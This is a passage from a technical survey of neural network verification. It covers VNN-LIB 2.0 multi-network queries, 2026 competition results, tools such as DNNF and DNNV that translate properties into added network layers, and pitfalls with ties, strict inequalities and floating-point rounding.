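  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network after
  (equal-to before)
  (declare-input U real [1,1])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] -1.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= (- U[0,0] X[0,0]) 0.1)
             (<= (- X[0,0] U[0,0]) 0.1)))
(assert (or (> (- V[0,0] Y[0,0]) 0.5)
            (> (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.5)))
```

As in the old format, the assertions describe a counterexample, so the property holds if no inputs satisfy all of them. The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same model file. An "isomorphic-to" line means that two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, for instance before and after retraining. Either line lets the solver determine which neurons match.

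Since assertions can mention inputs and outputs together, LinearizeNN no longer needs its skip connection. A query can also refer to a hidden layer, which previously required another skip connection from that layer to the end. To do so, the query must use the name of an internal value in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues let users name inputs and outputs as they like so that exporting a model again doesn't break old queries, but it can still break queries about hidden layers.

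Every variable also has a numeric type. Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result, but many verifiers treat them as exact functions of real numbers. The type "real" explicitly allows the solver to do this, though its answer may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs. The distinction can matter for monotonicity, because rounding might make the output drop slightly between two nearby inputs even if the exact function never decreases.

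The type rules also make it awkward to compare a network with its quantised version, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Engineers often quantise a network and want to know whether its answers stay close to the original's. Version 2.0 allows two isomorphic networks to have different types, but it doesn't allow comparisons between numbers of different types. If quantisation changes the types of the inputs or outputs, they can be compared directly only by declaring everything as "real" and accepting the possible error.

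The new standard also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues wrote it in the proof assistant Agda, which checked that it is consistent. The definition makes it possible to prove that a program for merging networks preserves the meaning of every query, which was impossible under version 1.0. ONNX still lacks a formal semantics, so the definition takes the meaning of the network file as given.

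### What VNN-LIB 2.0 still cannot express

Queries contain no quantifiers such as "for every" or "there exists". The standard applies a single "there exists" to the whole query, which is satisfiable if some choice of inputs satisfies all the assertions. To refute "for every state there exists a safe control", a solver must find a state in which every control is unsafe, and version 2.0 cannot express this directly. If the best control is always one of a few known options, the query can list them, with one copy of the networks for each. Otherwise, someone still has to remove the quantifier by hand, as in the section on control.

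The format's arithmetic is also limited. Ladner and colleagues mention support for nonlinear operations, but the grammar that Roy and colleagues give includes only one, multiplication. This grammar can express the pendulum's energy, which contains a square, but it cannot express a sine or an exponential. The power-grid benchmark therefore still needs its attached physics component, and a softmax confidence threshold for three or more classes needs a layer of exponentials.

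### The first results

Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition had no version in the old format. Each contained 50 problems with a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. In the table, each cell gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Tool | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Nonlinear adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 34 + 16 |
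| PyRAT | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 |
| Vibecheck | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 |
| CORA | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | – |
| NNV | – | 0 + 50 | 18 + 1 |
| n2v | – | – | 23 + 16 |

The isomorphic benchmark is the most informative about comparing networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. On the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, where each problem involves only one network, the same four tools were almost level, each solving at least 184 of 186 problems.

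The results can't show how much the field has progressed since Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks when they wrote their report, so it doesn't give the size of the input regions. Two networks are much easier to compare on a small box than over all possible inputs.

All 50 monotonicity properties were false. A counterexample needs only two ordinary runs of the network, so this benchmark tests whether a tool can read the query and search for a suitable pair, not whether its bounds are tight. The 50 properties in the fourth benchmark, on a network with several kinds of input, were also false. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples to all of them, and no other tool solved any.

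Of the 50 cruise-control properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34, which leaves at most 16 that could be false, but PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property must therefore have been proved by one tool and given a counterexample by another, yet the organisers penalised no tool. This may be because their rules give full points to a counterexample whose outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but don't count it as evidence against another tool's proof. The disputed property probably holds or fails by less than that amount.

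SuperSimple, the tool that never branches, solved none of these problems. This result is weak evidence of how much branching matters here, since a tool that cannot read queries with several networks would also solve none.

### How tools handle several networks

A solver that accepts two networks may still merge them internally. Merging suits the query in the example, because its permitted pairs of X and U form a diagonal band, whereas α,β-CROWN starts from a box. The simplest way to turn the band into a box is to replace U with X + d, which joins the two networks at their inputs, as a merged model does.

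The published descriptions don't make clear what each tool does. α,β-CROWN works on general computation graphs, so a single graph containing two copies of a network would fit its design. However, the competition report's entries for α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and CORA don't mention queries with several networks. Agate, which compiles everything into a single model, did not enter any of these four benchmarks.

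Only PyRAT's developers discuss the question, and they say that "relational zonotopic domains" handle relations between inputs and networks. A zonotope represents each neuron as a linear function of shared variables, plus new variables for the errors that relaxation introduces. Two copies that take the same input x are therefore linked through x, but if each copy has its own error variables, most of the looseness in the bounds remains. In the example with f, a standard zonotope over both copies gives a lower bound of −1.96, which is looser than CROWN's −1.7 and much looser than the −0.4 obtained by tracking differences. PyRAT may link the copies more closely than this, but its entry gives no details.

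Version 2.0 doesn't require every tool to support such queries. According to Roy and colleagues, a tool can declare through the standard's command-line interface that it accepts only one network. They introduced this option so that developers could adopt the new format without first adding all its features.

The new format can make proofs easier, depending on how a solver uses the "equal-to" and "isomorphic-to" lines. A solver that ignores them and builds one graph gets the same bounds as it would from a merged file, although users no longer have to write the merging script. Running one solver on the same queries with and without those lines would measure the benefit, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

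## Tools that translate formulas into networks, and the errors they can introduce

The taxiing, power-grid and database benchmarks have extra layers that their designers added by hand. A program can instead build such layers from a formula, which saves work and avoids slips such as a reversed subtraction. But an error in the program can affect every property it translates. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer introduced one such program, DNNF, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* in 2021.

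### One property, step by step

DroNet is a network that steers a small drone using a 200 by 200 pixel greyscale camera image. It outputs a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to collide with something. The property to be verified is that, for any image, S lies between −5° and 5° whenever P is at most 0.1.

DNNF first negates the property, so that the formula describes a violation, and then rewrites it as an "or" of "and"s:

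(P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5) or (P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5).

Each bracket describes one kind of violation, and DNNF builds a separate network for each. The property holds exactly when neither kind can occur.

For the first bracket, DNNF replaces S < −5 with S ≤ −c, where −c is the next number below −5 that the computer can represent. It then appends a layer with one ReLU for each inequality, followed by a layer with two outputs:

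N₀ = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + c) and N₁ = 0.

Each ReLU is zero exactly when its inequality holds, so N₀ is zero at a violation and positive everywhere else. The property now requires N₀ > N₁ for every image. This looks like an ordinary robustness property of a two-class classifier, in which every image must be assigned to class 0 ("no violation").

DNNF also adds a layer at the front that rescales inputs from between 0 and 1 to their permitted ranges. DroNet's pixels already lie between 0 and 1, so the layer doesn't change them. If a property involves the input, a skip connection carries the input to the end of the network.

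An image is safe in this network if P > 0.1 or S > −c, so N₀ expresses an "or". The canonical form described earlier would use a maximum layer instead. A bound-based verifier replaces the two ReLUs with lower lines, which gives

N₀ ≥ α(P − 0.1) + β(S + c),

with α and β between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is positive for every image only if some fixed weighted average of the two clauses is, which is also what a maximum layer requires. With the best slopes and no branching, neither encoding can prove a property that the other can't.

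However, the sum gives less information when the proof fails. Setting both slopes to zero always gives a bound of 0, so the best bound is 0 whether the proof failed narrowly or by a wide margin. In the earlier example with g₁ and g₂, the maximum layer gave −0.5 and the sum gives 0, although the sum's true minimum is 1. The sum's bounds are therefore of little use to a verifier that compares bounds to decide where to branch.

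### Searching for counterexamples with attacks

Shriver and colleagues designed the translation mainly for adversarial attacks, which follow a network's gradient to find an input that changes a classifier's answer. The translation lets these attacks search for violations of an "if–then" property about angles and probabilities, which most of them can't otherwise do because they accept only a classifier and a required class.

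The sum suits this search because its gradient can include both terms. For an image with P = 0.4 and S = 2, N₀ is about 0.3 + 7 = 7.3, and gradient descent on N₀ reduces both the collision probability and the angle. Once P falls below 0.1, the first ReLU becomes flat and the search reduces only the angle. A maximum layer would pass on the gradient of only the larger term. An attack also needs no relaxation, so the added layers cannot loosen one.

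To test the approach, Shriver and colleagues compared six search tools with the verifiers Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify. Five of the search tools were adversarial attacks, and the sixth, TensorFuzz, tried random changes to inputs. Each run had eight processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and one hour. The table counts a violation if any tool of that type found it.

| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by search tools |
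|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, a self-driving car | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Comparisons between digit scores | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The median time to find a violation across all benchmarks was 16 seconds. On the small ACAS Xu networks, Neurify was often faster than the attacks, but the search tools found three violations that the verifiers missed. TensorFuzz did best there, with only five inputs to vary, and found no violations on DAVE, which has 30,000 inputs. Going from the smaller DAVE network, with about 10,000 neurons, to the larger one, with 83,000, raised the search tools' median time only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds, but no verifier found a violation on the larger network.

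Some of these differences have little to do with search. The verifiers scored zero on DroNet because they didn't support its residual connections, and ERAN only tries to prove properties. All the verifiers are also old, and current ones usually run an attack first. The experiment counts only violations, so it gives no evidence about whether DNNF's layers make true properties harder to prove.

### From one network per clause to a single model

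*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a second tool, which uses the same translation for proofs. It takes a property written in a small language based on Python and converts it for any of 13 verifiers. In one example, a network that recognises clothing must score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever it classifies an image as a coat. The negation of this property is a single "and" of ten inequalities, nine that make "coat" the top class and one that puts "pullover" below "sneaker". DNNV therefore needs only one extra network, with ten added ReLUs.

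Some verifiers accept limits on output values but not on the predicted class. For these, DNNV replaces the final test with N₀ > 0, as its documentation page *Property Reduction* describes. DNNV also simplifies the network itself, for example by folding a normalisation layer into the layer before it. These steps increased the number of runnable verifier–benchmark pairs from 68 to 166, out of 223 that Shriver and colleagues considered possible. A verifier that can run on a benchmark may still fail to prove anything.

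Building one network per clause becomes inefficient when there are many clauses. Ordinary robustness with 200 classes has 199 kinds of violation, one for each competing class, so DNNF would create 199 problems that each contain the same original network. Agate, also by Shriver, avoids this duplication by using a single model, in which one pass through the original network can serve every clause. All the clauses' outputs must then be positive, and expressing this "and" with a minimum layer could reduce precision.

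Agate's 955 faulty answers in the 2026 competition are not evidence against using a single model. Shriver partly blames a bug, which Shriver has since fixed, that made counterexamples invalid as Agate prepared them for output. This would explain why Ladner and colleagues counted only proofs among Agate's correct answers. Agate searches for counterexamples with a simple attack, as does SuperSimple, which found 1,007 valid ones. Agate may therefore well have found several hundred real violations and reported them incorrectly.

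### Formulas about time

Shriver and colleagues surveyed 17 existing benchmarks and found that their algorithm could express all the properties in 16 of them. The exception was an adaptive cruise control system, whose properties describe how the car behaves over time. They suggested handling such properties by unrolling, which means chaining one copy of the system for each time step.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) translates formulas of signal temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "the distance always recovers within five seconds", into ReLU networks. The translation uses the logic's standard numerical measure, called robustness, which here means how well a formula holds, not how stable a classifier is. The robustness of "f > c" is f − c. "Always" takes the minimum over the time steps, "eventually"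 takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. ReLUs can compute minimums and maximums, so any such formula over a finite number of steps becomes a ReLU network if f is linear. If the controller and the machine's dynamics are also ReLU networks, verification reduces to bounding the output of one ReLU network.

The formula usually adds few neurons. For example, a formula might require that at each of the steps 0 to 20, the distance exceeds ten metres either then or within the next five steps. Each "eventually" is a maximum of six numbers and needs five ReLUs, and the "always" is a minimum of 21 numbers and needs 20. The total is 125 ReLUs, in eight layers if the comparisons are arranged as a tree. The chain of controller and dynamics networks has to cover 25 transitions. If the controller and the dynamics have 100 ReLUs each, the chain contains 5,000 ReLUs, and the formula adds only 2.5%.

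Chaining the copies is more likely to cause trouble, because the bounds can get looser at each step. Suppose the next state is 1.5x + u and the controller returns u = −x, so the state halves each time. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, so it multiplies the width of the range by 2.5 at each step. After five steps, it gives a range almost 100 times as wide as the initial range, when the true range is only about 3% as wide. A backward pass would combine the terms into 0.5x in this linear example, but it can't remove the errors that unstable ReLUs introduce.

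For networks with other activations, Hashemi and colleagues instead compute a Lipschitz constant L for the controller and machine together. If L applies to the formula's value, then a value of 0.3 from one starting state proves the property for every starting state less than 0.3/L away. They describe this approach as sound and complete, and demonstrate their methods on several example systems.

Even an exact translation covers only the sampled times. A car may keep its distance at every sampled time and still come too close between two of them. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues point out that the same formula can be true or false for the same motion, depending on the sampling times.

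### Ties and strict inequalities

In DNNF's networks, N₀ and N₁ are both zero whenever the property is violated, so every violation is a tie. Shriver and colleagues write that the network then predicts class 1 ("violation"). But common software, including NumPy's argmax function, returns the first of any tied maximums, which here is class 0. A search tool that relied on it would miss every violation. The version of TensorFuzz in the experiment avoids this by checking directly whether N₀ ≤ N₁.

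A verifier with the wrong rule for ties would make a worse mistake, because it could certify every property, including false ones. N₀ is a sum of ReLUs, so it is never negative, and the margin N₀ − N₁ is at least zero for every input and every property. In classification, a tie often counts as a win for the required class. Under that rule, a correct proof that the margin is never negative would be enough to certify any property.

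Strict inequalities are also easy to mistranslate. The DroNet illustration in both the paper and the documentation uses S ≤ −5 and a bias of exactly 5, which counts the permitted angle −5° as a violation. DNNF's algorithm instead uses the next smaller number, about −5.0000005 in 32-bit arithmetic. This works if S is always a 32-bit number, but a verifier that treats the network as a function of real numbers would accept an angle of −5.0000002°, which breaks the original rule. The difference is negligible for a drone, but the error is in the unsafe direction. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that the step assumes a next smaller number exists, which holds for floating-point numbers but not for the reals. At the time of the 2026 competition, Agate did not support strict inequalities.

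Negation causes the same problem in temporal formulas as in ordinary and/or formulas. Chevallier and colleagues note that a value of exactly 0 doesn't determine whether a formula or its negation is true, so only positive values are safe to accept.

### Rounding in the added layers

The added layers perform extra arithmetic, and each operation can introduce a rounding error. Suppose class 1 must score at least as high as class 2. The property is violated when z₁ < z₂, which DNNF rewrites as z₁ − z₂ ≤ −ε, where ε is the smallest positive number the computer can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic. The added neuron computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂ + ε), and an output of 0 signals a violation. If both scores are 5, the property holds and the neuron should output ε. But if the software adds ε to z₁ first, 5 + ε rounds to 5, and the neuron outputs 0, incorrectly signaling a violation.

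Merging a specification matrix into the last layer, which earlier sections recommended for tighter bounds, also changes the rounding, so the original and merged networks are identical only in exact arithmetic. Just below 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If two scores of that size differ by less than this, the two networks may rank them differently.

Rounding in DNNF's front layer can push an input outside its permitted range. For example, on a computer that keeps three significant digits, the width of the range from −0.0095 to 0.996 is rounded from 1.0055 to 1.01. The layer multiplies its input by this width and adds the lower limit, so an input of 1 becomes 1.01 − 0.0095 = 1.0005, which rounds to 1.00 and exceeds the upper limit. Errors in 32-bit arithmetic are far smaller, but the 2026 competition allowed no tolerance on inputs, so even these could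 invalidate a counterexample.

### Tolerance depends on scale

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a true property can become false once its constraints are relaxed. One tool could then prove the property while another returned an accepted counterexample.

In 2026, the organisers ran each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, the standard software for running ONNX files. They then applied the output tolerance of 0.0001 described in the previous section.

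The tolerance is absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the added layers. Suppose a final output must never be negative. Multiplying the last layer by a positive constant does not change the property's meaning. Input A gives 0.05, so it clearly satisfies the property. Input B is so close to the boundary that the tool calculates a slightly negative output, while the organisers' run gives 0.00002.

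| Last layer multiplied by | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005, accepted | 0.00000002, accepted |
| 1 | 0.05, rejected | 0.00002, accepted |
| 1,000 | 50, rejected | 0.02, rejected |

A tool can earn full points for a "counterexample" to a true property when the scale is smallest, and lose 150 points over a harmless rounding difference when it is largest. Ordinary choices of unit have the same effect. If DroNet's angle were in radians, a tolerance of 0.0001 would equal 0.0057°, 57 times as large as a tolerance of 0.0001°. Measuring the error on the original network's outputs, in stated units, would at least stop the added layers from changing the rule.

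### Checking the translation

Counterexamples are easy to check by running the original network on the reported input and evaluating the original formula on the result, without any added layers. DNNV does this automatically.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) applies the idea to physical systems. Its tool, FLEXIFAL, trains a network to imitate a simulated system, then uses DNNF and DNNV to search the network for violations. It replays each violation on the system itself. If the violation doesn't occur there, FLEXIFAL adds a constraint that excludes it and searches again, until it finds a real violation or runs out of time. The replay exposes false alarms from both the translation and the imitation, but not real violations that either one causes the search to miss.

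A proof can't be replayed in this way because it covers all inputs. Testers can instead compare the original formula with the sign of the added output on many random inputs, which should quickly reveal a reversed inequality but will rarely hit an exact tie. Being certain that the translation is correct requires a proof about the translator. Shriver and colleagues give a pen-and-paper proof for DNNF that the original property holds exactly when all the new problems do. However, it doesn't fully cover either real or floating-point arithmetic. Its treatment of strict inequalities assumes that each number has a next smaller one, which is false for the reals, and other steps assume exact arithmetic, which rules out floating-point rounding.

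The formal semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 gives such proofs a precise starting point. Roy and colleagues also want it to support machine-checked proofs about solvers and the tools that generate queries. One remaining obstacle is that ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but it had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues' paper appeared.

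Researchers have checked part of the translation by machine for temporal logic. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) defines a logic over finite sequences in the proof assistant Isabelle and generates code from the definition for use with PyTorch, to avoid errors from translating by hand. Chevallier and colleagues extended this work to signal temporal logic. They proved in Isabelle that a formula holds when its value is positive and fails when its value is negative, and that their gradient function is correct. They then used Isabelle to generate the program instead of rewriting the logic by hand.

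Both projects use the value to train networks, for example to plan a robot's path, rather than to produce layers for a verifier. Their theorems are about real numbers, but training uses floating-point arithmetic. Still, a generator that wrote the same definitions as ONNX layers would be close to a verified translator, though no such tool appears to exist yet.

Ladner and colleagues give the competition a related long-term goal of requiring solvers to supply proofs that another program can check. For a compiled property, such a proof would confirm that the added output stays positive, but it would establish the original property only if the translator had encoded it correctly.
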